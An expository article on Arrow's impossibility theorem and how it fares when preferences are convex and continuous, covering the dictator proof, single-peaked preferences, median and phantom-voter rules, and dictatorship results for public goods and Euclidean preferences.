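# Arrow's impossibility theorem under convexity and continuity assumptions

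## Arrow's theorem, convexity and continuity

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into a collective one. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked it out as a graduate student and published it in 1950, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. It concerns rules that combine individual rankings of some options into a single ranking for society. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. Suppose also that society prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that every such rule has a dictator, a person whose every strict preference becomes society's.

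Arrow's theorem assumes no structure on the options, which may be candidates, laws or distributions of income. In economics, the options are typically quantities, such as amounts of two public goods, shares of a stock of bread and wine, or probabilities of winning various prizes, and there is a range of compromises between any two of them. Economists also tend to assume that preferences over these quantities are continuous (a tiny change in the options does not reverse a strict preference) and convex (roughly, a compromise is at least as good as the worse of the two options it lies between). These assumptions exclude many of the rankings used in Arrow's proof, so the theorem does not automatically apply. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) surveys the settings that economists care about and finds that some version of the theorem usually holds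 anyway, the main exception being preferences along a single dimension. The results are more mixed for rules that only have to choose from the sets of options an economy could actually offer.

### Three voters and a cycle

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority voting can produce cyclic preferences. Arrow's version has three voters and three policies, say disarmament (A), cold war (B) and hot war (C).

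| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. A consistent ranking would then put A above C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority therefore has no consistent ranking, although each voter does. Whichever policy the three adopt, two of them agree on another they would prefer. Arrow thought he saw the same pattern in the Congress of his day, which was choosing between no federal aid to education, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

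The question is then whether some procedure other than majority voting avoids this problem. Earlier writers had examined procedures one at a time, but Arrow listed the properties a procedure ought to have and asked which procedures have them all.

### The theorem

A finite group of at least two people faces a set of alternatives. Each person has a preference ordering, which means that they can compare any two alternatives, possibly finding them equally good, and that their comparisons are transitive. If they find x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then they find x at least as good as z. A profile lists one ordering for each person. Three alternatives have 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so there are 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles for three people.

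A social welfare function is a rule that assigns a social ordering to every admissible profile. Social preferences, like individual ones, must therefore be transitive, so majority voting on three alternatives is not a social welfare function if Condorcet's profile is admissible. The classic theorem assumes that every profile is admissible, a condition called unrestricted domain. Arrow imposed three more conditions, stated here in their now standard form.

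The Pareto condition requires society to strictly prefer x to y whenever everyone does. Stronger versions also cover cases in which some people are indifferent.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA: if every person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, then society ranks x against y the same way in both. Majority voting satisfies this, because to compare x and y one only has to count heads on x and y. Scoring rules do not. Arrow described a club with three members and four candidates, in which a first place earns 4 points, a second place 3, and so on down to 1. Members 1 and 2 rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and member 3 ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x gets 10 points and z gets 8. Now let members 1 and 2 think less of y and move it below z. Nobody has changed their mind about x and z, yet z now has 10 points as well and the two tie. (Arrow's own illustration deletes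 y from the ballot, which also produces a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) objects to a similar example of his, about a candidate who dies, that losing a candidate is not the same as a change in anybody's preferences.)

Non-dictatorship requires that no person be a dictator. A dictator is someone whose strict preference for x over y becomes society's for every x and y and every admissible profile. When a dictator is indifferent between x and y, other people's preferences may still affect society's ranking of the two.

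Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more alternatives, no social welfare function with an unrestricted domain satisfies the Pareto condition, IIA and non-dictatorship together. With two alternatives, majority voting satisfies all of them.

"Dictator" is a technical term that can mislead, especially when the domain is restricted. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a committee of three that votes by majority. One member has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. He is always on the winning side, so he meets the definition of a dictator, although he controls nothing. With an unrestricted domain, the word comes closer to its ordinary meaning, because the dictator's preference prevails even when everyone else holds the opposite one.

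### The proof

The argument tracks which groups of people can force a social preference. A group G is almost decisive for a over b if society ranks a above b whenever everyone in G does and everyone outside G ranks b above a. G is decisive for a over b if society ranks a above b whenever everyone in G does, however the others rank them. The steps below come from *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (Abramsky 2014), which tidies up Arrow's later version.

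Suppose a group G is almost decisive for a over b, and let c be any third alternative. Suppose also that everyone in G ranks the alternatives a, b, c (best first) and everyone else ranks them b, c, a. Society ranks a above b because G is almost decisive for a over b, and it ranks b above c by the Pareto condition because everyone does. By transitivity, it ranks a above c. Only the members of G prefer a to c, and everyone else prefers c to a. By IIA, society's ranking of a and c depends only on how individuals rank those two, so society ranks a above c whenever preferences split this way. G is therefore almost decisive for a over c.

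Similarly, a profile in which members of G rank the alternatives c, a, b and everyone else ranks them b, c, a shows that G is almost decisive for c over b. We can therefore replace either member of the pair with a third alternative, and repeated replacements reach every ordered pair. For example, they lead from a over b to a over c, then to b over c, and then to the reversed pair, b over a.

One more profile shows that G is fully decisive. Let everyone in G have the ranking a, c, b, and let everyone else put c on top and rank a and b however they like. Society ranks a above c because G is almost decisive for that pair, and c above b because everyone does. So society ranks a above b, regardless of how those outside G rank the two. A group that is almost decisive for a single pair is therefore decisive for all pairs. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) gets much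 of this from one profile on four alternatives: G ranks them x, a, b, y, and everyone else prefers x to a and b to y. The longer argument has an advantage in economic settings because it never has to arrange more than three alternatives at once.

Next comes the step that shrinks the group. Take a decisive group with two or more members and split it into two parts, V and W. Consider this profile:

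| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone outside | a | b | c |
| V | b | c | a |
| W | c | a | b |

This is Condorcet's cycle again, with groups in place of the three voters. Everyone in V and W prefers c to a, and together they are decisive, so society puts c above a. If society also puts c above b, then W is almost decisive for c over b, because only W prefers c to b and everyone else prefers b to c. By the first half of the proof, W is then decisive for everything. If society instead finds b at least as good as c, transitivity puts b above a, since c is above a. Only V prefers b to a, so V is decisive for everything. In both cases, one of the two smaller groups is decisive on its own.

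By the Pareto condition, the group of all people is decisive. When a decisive group of more than one person is split in two, one of the parts is decisive, so repeated splitting leads to a single decisive person, who is the dictator. The argument requires a finite population, because with infinitely many people the splitting might never reach one person. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) and Abramsky state the same fact using ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a family of groups in which, among other things, any two groups overlap and, for every group, either it or its complement belongs to the family. The decisive groups form an ultrafilter, and in a finite population every ultrafilter consists of all the groups that contain some particular person.

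### Where the proof can fail

The argument above requires that people could hold the orderings of a, b and c that its profiles assign to them. Three alternatives form a free triple if everybody may rank them in any of the 13 possible ways, independently of how others rank them. Arrow's 1950 statement already used this idea, requiring only three alternatives that people are "free to order in any way". Economic assumptions can easily prevent a triple from being free. If b contains more of every good than a does, and everyone wants more, nobody ranks a above b, so no profile can include that ranking. A free triple also yields a dictator only over its own three alternatives. Extending the dictator's power further requires other free triples that share two alternatives with the first, a requirement Arrow overlooked in his 1951 book.

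The first half of the proof uses transitivity of the social preference only to link strict preferences. If a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c. The shrinking step also uses it to link a strict preference to a possible tie, when b is at least as good as c and c is above a. If strict social preference must be transitive but social indifference need not be, the first half still works but the shrinking step fails, so decisive groups can stay large. Allan Gibbard showed that there is then an oligarchy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. An oligarchy is a group that gets its way when all its members agree, and each member can block any strict social preference that runs against their own. A small oligarchy is hardly an improvement on a dictator, and if the oligarchy is everyone, a single objector can stop society from strictly ranking two alternatives.

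Arrow later defended transitivity on the grounds that collective choices should not depend on the path taken to reach them. With Condorcet's cycle they do, even when the voters' preferences stay the same. If the first votes are A against B and B against C, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final vote between them. If the first votes are instead A against C and B against C, the winners are C and B, and B wins the final vote.

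The proof applies IIA only to pairs of alternatives. It carries a result from one profile to another when each person ranks some two alternatives the same way in both. Arrow's 1950 condition was more general. It required the choice from a set S of available alternatives to depend only on people's rankings within S. Economists call S the feasible set, and some papers call it an agenda. If any two alternatives can make up an S, Arrow's condition is equivalent to the pairwise one. But his first example of an S was a consumer's budget plane, which has infinitely many points. Le Breton and Weymark call the use of finite agendas unnatural in many economic problems, where the feasible set might be every allocation that a given technology and stock of resources can produce. If nobody ever has to choose from exactly two alternatives, it is less obvious why the social ranking of those two should depend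 only on how people rank them.

### Mixtures, convex sets and compact sets

Quantities can be combined in weighted averages. A mixture of x and y is λx + (1 − λ)y, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. For example, an equal mixture of the bundles (4 loaves, 0 glasses of wine) and (0 loaves, 4 glasses) is (2 loaves, 2 glasses). All mixtures of two bundles lie on the straight line segment that joins them (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023, *Models in Microeconomic Theory*).

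A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. An interval is convex, and so are a filled triangle and the set of bundles a consumer can afford at fixed prices. A set of three separate points is not convex, and neither is a ring, because the segment between two opposite points of the ring crosses the hole.

A set of such quantities is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary. Without compactness, there may be no best choice even for one person with simple tastes. If someone who wants as much bread as possible can have any amount less than ten loaves, there is always a slightly larger amount than the one they pick. Any finite set is compact, so the problem with Condorcet's three policies is not a lack of compactness.

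A preference is continuous if, for every alternative x, the set of alternatives at least as good as x and the set of alternatives no better than x both contain their boundaries. The standard example of a discontinuous preference is that of a person who compares bundles by bread and uses wine only to break ties. They prefer (1 loaf, 5 glasses) to (1 loaf, 4 glasses), but removing any bread from the first bundle, however little, reverses the preference. For lotteries, and for preferences that may be intransitive, *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) uses a related condition: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is as good as q. The bread-first preference violates this condition too. It ranks (1, 5) above (1, 4) and (1, 4) above (0, 5), but any mixture of (1, 5) and (0, 5) that includes some of (0, 5) has less than a full loaf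 and is therefore worse than (1, 4).

### Two meanings of "convex preference"

In ordinary economics, a preference is convex if a mixture of two alternatives is at least as good as the worse of them. For example, someone who likes bread with wine may be indifferent between 4 units of bread alone and 4 units of wine alone, but much prefer 2 units of each. Textbooks typically show convex preferences like this one, with indifference curves that bend toward the origin.

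The decision theorist Peter Fishburn used "convex" for something stronger, and Brandl and Brandt follow him. A preference is convex in Fishburn's sense if three conditions hold for any p, q and r. If p is better than q and at least as good as r, then p is better than every mixture that includes some of both. If p is worse than q and no better than r, then p is worse than every such mixture. If p is as good as q and as good as r, then it is as good as all their mixtures. The last condition rules out the preferences of someone who likes bread with wine, because that person finds (4, 0) and (0, 4) equally good but prefers (2, 2). Someone who cares only about the total number of items satisfies all three conditions. Geometrically, the set of alternatives as good as p has to be flat, such as a straight line in a triangle or a plane in a solid. Fishburn's condition implies the economist's (apply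 it to a pair and its mixtures), but the converse fails, as the bread and wine example shows.

Counting orderings shows how much each condition restricts preferences. Two alternatives x and y and their midpoint m can be ranked in 13 ways if preferences are unrestricted. Convexity in the economist's sense rules out the three rankings in which m comes strictly last, leaving 10. Fishburn's convexity leaves only three: x, m, y in that order, the reverse, and a three-way tie. Under either version, three points on a line cannot be ranked in all 13 ways, so the proof cannot use them.

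Convexity and continuity alone do not restrict how a preference ranks three points that do not lie on a line. We can assign the three points any utilities and give each mixture of them the corresponding weighted average. The resulting preference over the mixtures is continuous and convex in both senses, and it ranks the three points in whatever order we chose. This is the main reason Arrow's theorem so often still holds under these assumptions.

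### Three options and the triangle between them

Condorcet's alternatives A, B and C can be represented as the corners of a filled triangle. Each point inside is a mixture of the three, with weights that add up to one. A point may stand for a lottery over the alternatives, or for a way of dividing a budget or time between them. The filled triangle is compact and convex, while the set of three corners is compact but not convex.

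Filling in the triangle does not by itself avoid the impossibility. By the construction above, the corners A, B and C still form a free triple unless preferences are restricted further. A rule that produces a transitive social preference over the whole triangle, and satisfies the Pareto condition and IIA for pairs, therefore still has a dictator over A, B and C.

Cycles do less harm under convexity and continuity. Among three separate options, if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no option is best. In 1971 the economist Hugo Sonnenschein proved that a continuous and convex preference has a best element in every non-empty, compact and convex set, even if the preference is cyclic. An element is best here if nothing in the set is strictly better. So the triangle can contain a point that beats or ties with every other point, although each corner loses to another corner. For Condorcet's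 three voters, one natural way of extending majority rule to mixtures picks out the point with a third of each option. Brandl and Brandt take this as a reason to doubt the demand for transitivity. People usually defend that demand by saying that without it there may be no best option, but under these assumptions every non-empty, compact and convex feasible set has one.

They also change what IIA covers. Each of their feasible sets consists of all the mixtures of some of the original alternatives, so it is a corner, a whole edge, or the whole triangle. Two points in the interior each put some weight on A, B and C, so the smallest feasible set that contains both is the entire triangle, and the social ranking of the two points may depend on people's preferences over all of it. Under pairwise IIA it could depend only on how people rank those two points. For a pair of corners, the two conditions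 differ less, and sometimes not at all. If preferences are convex in Fishburn's sense, a person who prefers A to B ranks every point between them on the edge below A and above B. With expected-utility preferences, which rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of fixed utilities, the ranking of A and B determines the ranking of the whole edge.

Structural assumptions can therefore apply to preferences, feasible sets or the aggregation rule, and they affect the proof differently. Restrictions on preferences, such as a single policy dimension or selfish tastes for private goods, remove orderings, so the proof depends on whether enough free triples remain and whether they overlap. Restrictions on feasible sets leave preferences unchanged but weaken IIA, because a pair of alternatives may never be available by itself. Conditions on the rule can be relaxed, by allowing social preferences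 to be intransitive, or strengthened, by requiring them to vary continuously with individual preferences.

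## One policy dimension with single-peaked preferences

Suppose a town council must choose its public library's annual budget, anywhere from 0 to 12 million dollars. The alternatives form an interval, so any three of them lie on a line. Convexity then excludes so many orderings that no triple is free, and many nondictatorial rules satisfy IIA and the Pareto condition.

### From convex preferences to single peaks

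A preference is strictly convex if any mixture containing some of each of two different alternatives is better than the worse one. Suppose a council member's preference over budgets is strictly convex and continuous. Because the interval is compact, continuity guarantees a best budget p. Let x and y be two budgets above p, with x closer to p. Then x is a mixture of p and y, and y is the worse of those two, so x is better than y. The same argument works below p. The member therefore likes a budget less the farther it is from p in either direction. Economists call such a preference single-peaked, and p is its peak. The preference need not be symmetric. A member whose peak is 5 must prefer 6 to 7 and 4 to 3, but may rank 3 and 7 either way.

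The Scottish economist Duncan Black built a theory of committees on single-peaked preferences in 1948. He expected to find them where the choice is a number, such as the legal school-leaving age (Vlek 2009, *Duncan Black*). Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of a politician whose favorite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if his second choice were 70% and his third 40%.

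Strict convexity excludes six of the 13 ways to rank three budgets x < y < z, those in which y comes last or ties for last. Two of these are strict rankings (x, z, y and z, x, y). In the other four, y lies below a tie between x and z, ties with z below x, ties with x below z, or ties with both. Seven rankings remain, so no triple is free.

### Where Arrow's proof stops

The step of Arrow's proof that shrinks a decisive group uses Condorcet's cycle, in which each of the three alternatives is some voter's worst. On a line, one of the three lies between the other two, and a voter who ranks the middle one last does not have single-peaked preferences. If the policies are disarmament, cold war and hot war, in that order, that voter is voter 3, who ranks hot war first and cold war last.

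In Arrow's proof, a group that is almost decisive for one alternative over another is decisive over every pair, including the same pair reversed. With single-peaked preferences, only part of this step holds, and *Arrow's Theorem in Spatial Environments* (Ehlers and Storcken 2002) shows which part. Let a < b < c be budgets. A group that is almost decisive for a over b is decisive for a over c, and a group that is almost decisive for a over c is decisive for b over c. The same holds with the order reversed. But a group's power to force a lower budget over a higher one never gives it the power to force a higher one over a lower one.

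For example, let society prefer the higher of two budgets if everyone does, and the lower one otherwise. This rule satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition, and on single-peaked preferences its rankings are transitive. The lowest peak always ranks first. Each member alone is decisive for every lower budget over every higher one, but only the whole council is decisive in the other direction, so no member is a dictator.

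### Black's median voter theorem

By Black's theorem, if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, majority rule produces a transitive ranking with the median of the peaks at the top.

Say there are five council members, A to E, whose peaks are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each prefer whichever budget is closer to their peak. These are the votes on every pair of peaks:

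| Pair | For the lower | For the higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 wins |
| 2 and 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 wins |
| 2 and 8 | 2 | 2 | tie (C is indifferent) |
| 2 and 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 wins |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 wins |
| 3 and 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 wins |
| 3 and 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 wins |
| 5 and 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 wins |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 wins |
| 8 and 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 wins |

The council's ranking is 5, then 3, then 2 and 8 tied, then 10. The median peak, 5, also beats budgets that are nobody's favorite. It beats 4 with the votes of C, D and E, and it beats 5.6, the average of the peaks, with the votes of A, B and C. In general, the median beats any lower budget because a majority of voters have peaks at or above the median, and all of them prefer it to the lower budget. It beats any higher budget by the same reasoning, since a majority also have peaks at or below it.

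To prove transitivity, let a < b < c. Anyone who finds a at least as good as b must have a peak below b, and therefore strictly prefers both a and b to c. (Ehlers and Storcken use the same observation.) Suppose society finds a at least as good as b. Then at least half of the voters do, and since the number of voters is odd, more than half do. All of these voters prefer a and b to c, so society does as well, and its ranking is a, b, c, possibly with a tie between a and b. By the mirror-image argument, if society finds c at least as good as b, its ranking is c, b, a, possibly with a tie between c and b. Otherwise, society strictly prefers b to both a and c, and transitivity holds however it ranks a and c.

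In the example the council's ranking is the same as C's, but C is not a dictator. If C's peak moved to 9, the median would be 8, and 8 would beat 9 although C prefers 9. The majority's ranking can also differ from every voter's. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, put in terms of budgets, three voters rank budgets 1 to 4 in the orders 1, 2, 3, 4; 2, 3, 4, 1; and 3, 2, 1, 4. The majority ranks them 2, 3, 1, 4, which matches none of the three. This ranking is still single-peaked, and Elkind and colleagues prove that the majority's ranking always is when the number of voters is odd. So if the council can only choose from some smaller interval of budgets, it chooses the median peak or, if the interval excludes that peak, the endpoint nearest to it.

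### An even number of voters

Suppose E resigns, leaving peaks at 2, 3, 5 and 8. The council splits two to two between 3 and 5 and between 2 and 5, but it prefers 3 to 2 by three votes to one. Given the two ties, transitivity requires 2 to be as good as 3, so majority rule no longer gives an ordering. The proof above fails at the step from "at least half" to "more than half".

Strict majority preference is still transitive, as Le Breton and Weymark point out, and all budgets from 3 to 5 still lose to no other. Black let the committee chair settle ties. Counting the chair's preference twice makes the number of preferences odd and the ranking transitive, but the rule is no longer anonymous.

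*May's theorem in one dimension* shows that when preferences are single-peaked and nobody is ever indifferent, a voting rule can satisfy the Pareto condition, produce transitive social preferences, and treat all people alike and all alternatives alike only if it is majority rule with an odd number of voters. With four members, the council therefore has to favor some members or some budgets if its rule is to meet the first two conditions.

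### Phantom voters

Generalized median rules favor some budgets over others. For a council of n members, such a rule adds n − 1 fixed single-peaked preferences to the members' own and applies majority rule to all of them. The total, 2n − 1, is always odd, so Black's theorem gives a transitive ranking. Border and Jordan (1981) introduced the term "phantom voters" for the fixed preferences in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*. A phantom voter may also always prefer a smaller budget, or always a larger one.

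These rules satisfy three conditions that matter here:

- IIA: the phantoms' rankings of x and y never change, so the vote on x and y depends only on how the members rank those two.
- The Pareto condition: there are n members and only n − 1 phantoms, so if all members prefer x to y, x has a majority.
- Anonymity: the rule counts preferences without regard to whose they are.

For the four members with peaks at 2, 3, 5 and 8, there are three phantoms. If two of them always want less and one always wants more, they add one net vote for the lower budget in every comparison. This breaks the ties, and the council ranks 3 above 2 and 2 above 5. If all three want less, the lowest peak wins. If all three have their peak at the current budget, the budget changes only when all four members want to move it in the same direction. When n is odd, if half of the phantoms want less and half want more, they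 cancel out and the result is ordinary majority rule.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, devised rules of this kind to pick a single winner so that nobody gains by misstating their preferences. With three or more possible winners and no restriction on preferences, only a dictatorship achieves this, but when preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median peak also does. In the five-member council, B would like less than 5, but reporting a peak below 3 changes nothing, and reporting one above 5 can only raise the result. Moulin proved that the anonymous and efficient rules with this property are exactly those that take the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed ones. Le Breton and Weymark turned his rules into social welfare functions by using whole preferences in place of peaks.

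### Every rule that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition

Ehlers and Storcken described all the social welfare functions that satisfy IIA and the Pareto condition when people may hold any single-peaked preferences. For each group S, the ranking for S is society's ranking when members of S always prefer a smaller budget and everyone else always prefers a larger one. In any profile where the members of S prefer x to some higher budget y and everyone else prefers y to x, each person ranks x and y as in that extreme case, so by IIA society must do the same. The rule is therefore determined by one fixed ranking for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups (including the empty group and the group of everyone), plus a way of settling some ties.

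Each ranking on the list must be strictly convex but need not be continuous. By the Pareto condition, the ranking for the empty group must always place larger budgets higher, and the ranking for the group of everyone must always place smaller budgets higher. Adding people to a group can only shift its ranking toward lower budgets. Ehlers and Storcken proved that every such list yields a social welfare function satisfying IIA and the Pareto condition, and that all such functions arise this way.

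Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, the ranking for S is "less is better" if S contains a majority and "more is better" otherwise. Under a dictatorship, it is "less is better" whenever S contains the dictator. Other lists give a group power over only part of the line. Suppose the four-member council uses one phantom that always wants less, one that always wants more and one whose peak is 4. Any two members who agree can then force a lower budget over a higher one if both budgets are at least 4, but not if both are below 4. The other two members can force a higher budget over a lower one if both budgets are at most 4.

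The list does not always determine how society ranks x and y when they lie on opposite sides of society's peak, for instance because some people are indifferent between them. In these cases society prefers everything between x and y to both of them, and prefers both of them to everything else. Society can therefore rank x and y in any way without violating transitivity, as long as the ranking depends only on how people rank the two. If the social ranking must also be continuous, x and y have to tie.

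The list also explains why there are n − 1 phantoms. If the rule is anonymous, the ranking for S depends only on the size of S, which leaves n + 1 rankings. The Pareto condition fixes the first and the last, and the n − 1 in between are the phantoms. An anonymous rule still need not be a generalized median rule, because it may settle ties differently or its fixed rankings may be discontinuous in ways that single-peaked preferences are not.

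### How far the result reaches

Majority rule can cycle when preferences are convex but not strictly convex. Fishburn (1973) examined the orderings of three points that single-peakedness excludes and showed that, with five or more voters, admitting any one of them can produce a cycle. In one of his cases, applied to budgets of 2, 5 and 8, two voters rank them 8, 5, 2, one ranks them 5, 2, 8, and two prefer 2 and are indifferent between 5 and 8. The last two voters' preference is convex in the economist's sense, since 5 is no worse than the worse of 2 and 8, but it is not strictly convex. Now 2 beats 8 by three votes to two, 8 beats 5 by two to one, and 5 beats 2 by three to two. Ehlers and Storcken show that if an odd number of voters (at least three) may hold any single-peaked preferences, then adding even one preference that is not strictly convex makes majority rule intransitive for some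 profile.

People must also agree on how the alternatives line up. Each of Condorcet's three rankings is single-peaked on some order of the alternatives, but no single order works for all three. Agreement is plausible for budgets, which have a numerical order, and less so for candidates or for bills with several provisions. In Arrow's example of federal aid to education, the three options seem to have a natural order by amount of aid, but someone who wants aid for all schools may still prefer no aid to aid that leaves out parochial schools. Elkind and colleagues give a quick check based on the fact that, in a single-peaked profile, at least one of any three alternatives is never ranked last among the three. Fishburn shows that strict majority preference stays transitive under the slightly weaker requirement that people share an order for each set of three alternatives, even if these orders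 cannot be combined into one.

Finally, the alternatives must lie along one dimension. If the council sets the parks budget at the same time, the alternatives are points in a plane. Three such points need not lie on a line, so free triples can occur again. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's result no longer holds when candidates differ along several dimensions. Ehlers and Storcken prove that over any compact, convex set of policies with a non-empty interior in two or more dimensions, IIA and the Pareto condition again imply a dictator, even if everyone prefers whatever is closest to their ideal point.

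## Several public goods with continuous, convex preferences

Suppose the council now decides on libraries and parks together. An alternative is a bundle of two quantities, so (1, 4) stands for one unit of library services and four units of parkland. Both are public goods, so every resident gets the same bundle, but residents may disagree about how much parkland a unit of library services is worth. In this setting, IIA and the Pareto condition imply that there is a dictator even if all preferences are continuous and convex.

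### Continuity alone

Continuity alone excludes no ranking of three alternatives. Take the bundles (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1), and draw a small circle around each so that no two circles overlap. Set utility to zero outside the circles, and let it rise steadily to 2 at the center of the first circle, rise steadily to 1 at the center of the second, and stay at zero in the third. This utility function has no jumps, so the preference it represents is continuous, and it ranks (1, 4) first, (3, 3) second and (4, 1) third. Other heights give any of the 13 rankings. Le Breton and Weymark use this construction to show that every triple is free if people may hold any continuous preference over a connected set of alternatives (one that is all in one piece). Arrow's theorem then applies unchanged. The construction also works on a line, so majority rule worked for library budgets because preferences were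 convex.

Someone with the preference just described is indifferent between (0, 0) and (100, 100). Economists usually rule this out by assuming that preferences over goods are strictly monotonic, meaning that people always prefer more of one good if they get no less of any other.

### The theorem

Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979), in *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, took all bundles of three or more public goods as the alternatives and allowed each person any preference that is continuous, strictly monotonic and convex in the economist's sense. They proved that every social welfare function that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition on this domain has a dictator. Le Breton and Weymark state the theorem for two or more goods and sketch the proof for two. With one good, the only strictly monotonic preference is "more is better",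 so everybody always agrees and, by the Pareto condition, everybody counts as a dictator.

The proof uses the local approach, which applies Arrow's theorem to three alternatives at a time and then combines the results.

### Free triples

Let x = (1, 4), y = (2, 2) and z = (4, 1). To check that they form a free triple, we need an admissible preference for each of the 13 rankings. Utility functions of the form aL + bP + c·min(L, P) are enough, where L is the amount of library services, P is the amount of parkland, a and b are positive, and c is positive or zero. The last term rewards a balance between the two goods. These functions represent continuous, strictly monotonic and convex preferences.

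| Ranking, best first | a, b, c | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1, 3, 0 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| x, then y and z tied | 1, 2, 0 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| x, z, y | 2, 3, 0 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| x and z tied, then y | 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| x and y tied, then z | 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| y, x, z | 1, 2, 4 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| y, then x and z tied | 1, 1, 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
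| all tied | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Swapping a and b exchanges the places of x and z, which yields the other five rankings.

If we replace (2, 2) with (3, 3), the triple is no longer free. The bundle (3, 2) lies on the segment between (1, 4) and (4, 1), so by convexity it is at least as good as the worse of those two. Since (3, 3) has more parkland than (3, 2) and the same library services, it is strictly better than the worse of (1, 4) and (4, 1), so it can never come last or tie for last. This excludes the same six rankings that strict convexity excludes for three budgets on a line.

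In general, three bundles of two goods form a free triple if no bundle has at least as much of both goods as another and the middle bundle lies below the straight line through the other two.

### From local dictators to one dictator

By IIA, society's ranking of x, y and z depends only on how people rank these three bundles, and people may rank them in any way. The rule therefore meets every assumption of Arrow's theorem on these bundles, so some person is a dictator over them. The same is true of every other free triple, but this argument doesn't rule out different dictators for different triples.

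Two free triples that share two bundles must have the same dictator. If they had different ones, we could choose a profile in which the two dictators disagree about the shared pair, and society would have to prefer each bundle of the pair to the other. A chain of overlapping triples therefore has a single dictator. Take the bundles (1, 4) and (2, 2), and a pair some distance away, (5, 8) and (6, 5). These four free triples link them:

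1. (5, 8), (6, 5), (20, 0)
2. (6, 5), (20, 0), (0, 20)
3. (20, 0), (0, 20), (1, 4)
4. (0, 20), (1, 4), (2, 2)

Each triple shares two bundles with the next, so whoever dictates over the first also dictates over the last. Two bundles far enough out along the axes link any two pairs in this way, provided neither bundle in a pair has at least as much of both goods as the other. Pairs that include a bundle on one of the axes need an extra link. In the remaining pairs, one bundle has more of one good and no less of the other. Everyone prefers that bundle, and by the Pareto condition so does society. So one person dictates over all bundles.

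Donald Campbell found a variation, also described by Le Breton and Weymark, that avoids the chain of triples. Suppose all quantities are positive, and consider any downward-sloping curve that bends toward the origin, like a textbook indifference curve. Any three bundles on it form a free triple, so each such curve has a dictator. If two curves cross, taking the higher one at each point gives another curve of the same kind. This curve shares infinitely many bundles with each of them, so all three have the same dictator. If two curves do not cross, some third curve crosses both, so they also have the same dictator.

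### Saturating domains

The same argument works for many other kinds of alternatives. Call a pair of alternatives trivial if some person can rank it in only one way, as with (1, 1) and (2, 3). Kalai and colleagues called a domain saturating if it has at least two nontrivial pairs and a chain of free triples links any two nontrivial pairs. They proved that IIA and the Pareto condition imply a dictator on every saturating domain where everyone has the same set of possible preferences.

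Without the requirement that everyone may hold the same preferences, a rule can satisfy IIA and the Pareto condition and still have no dictator. In an example from Le Breton and Weymark, two people may rank p, q and r in any way, but the first always puts a fourth alternative, s, on top, and the second always puts it at the bottom. If society ranks p, q and r as the first person does and always puts s last, the rule satisfies IIA. It also satisfies the Pareto condition, because the two people disagree about every pair that includes s. Neither person is a dictator, because the first is overruled on s and the second has no influence over p, q and r. The rule is unattractive, and Le Breton and Weymark prove that on any saturating domain one person still dictates over all nontrivial pairs. This difficulty does not arise with public goods, because every resident evaluates the same bundle.

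A domain need not be saturating to produce a dictator. Suppose that everyone either is indifferent between p and s or ranks p above q and q above s. Then no free triple contains both p and s, so no chain of free triples reaches that pair. But {p, q, r} and {q, r, s} are free triples that share the pair q and r, so one person dictates over both. Whenever this person prefers p to s, they also prefer p to q and q to s. Society then has these two preferences as well, so by transitivity it prefers p to s.

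### Preferences with an ideal point

A council that has to pay for its libraries and parks may not want as much as possible of both. Political scientists often assume that voters have Euclidean preferences, meaning that each voter has an ideal point in the space of policies and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it in straight-line distance. These preferences are much more uniform than the ones above, since a voter's ideal point determines their whole ranking. In one dimension they are single-peaked, so Black's theorem applies. Kim Border proved in 1984 that in two or more dimensions, IIA and the Pareto condition imply a dictator if ideal points may lie anywhere in the space.

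For any three points in the plane that do not lie on a line, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between two of them separates the ideal points of voters who prefer one from those of voters who prefer the other. The three bisectors meet at the center of the circle through the three points and cut the plane into six regions, one for each ranking without ties. The six half-lines that separate the regions give the rankings with one tie, and the center gives the three-way tie, for a total of 13 rankings. The three points therefore form a free triple if voters' ideal points can be at the center and anywhere near it.

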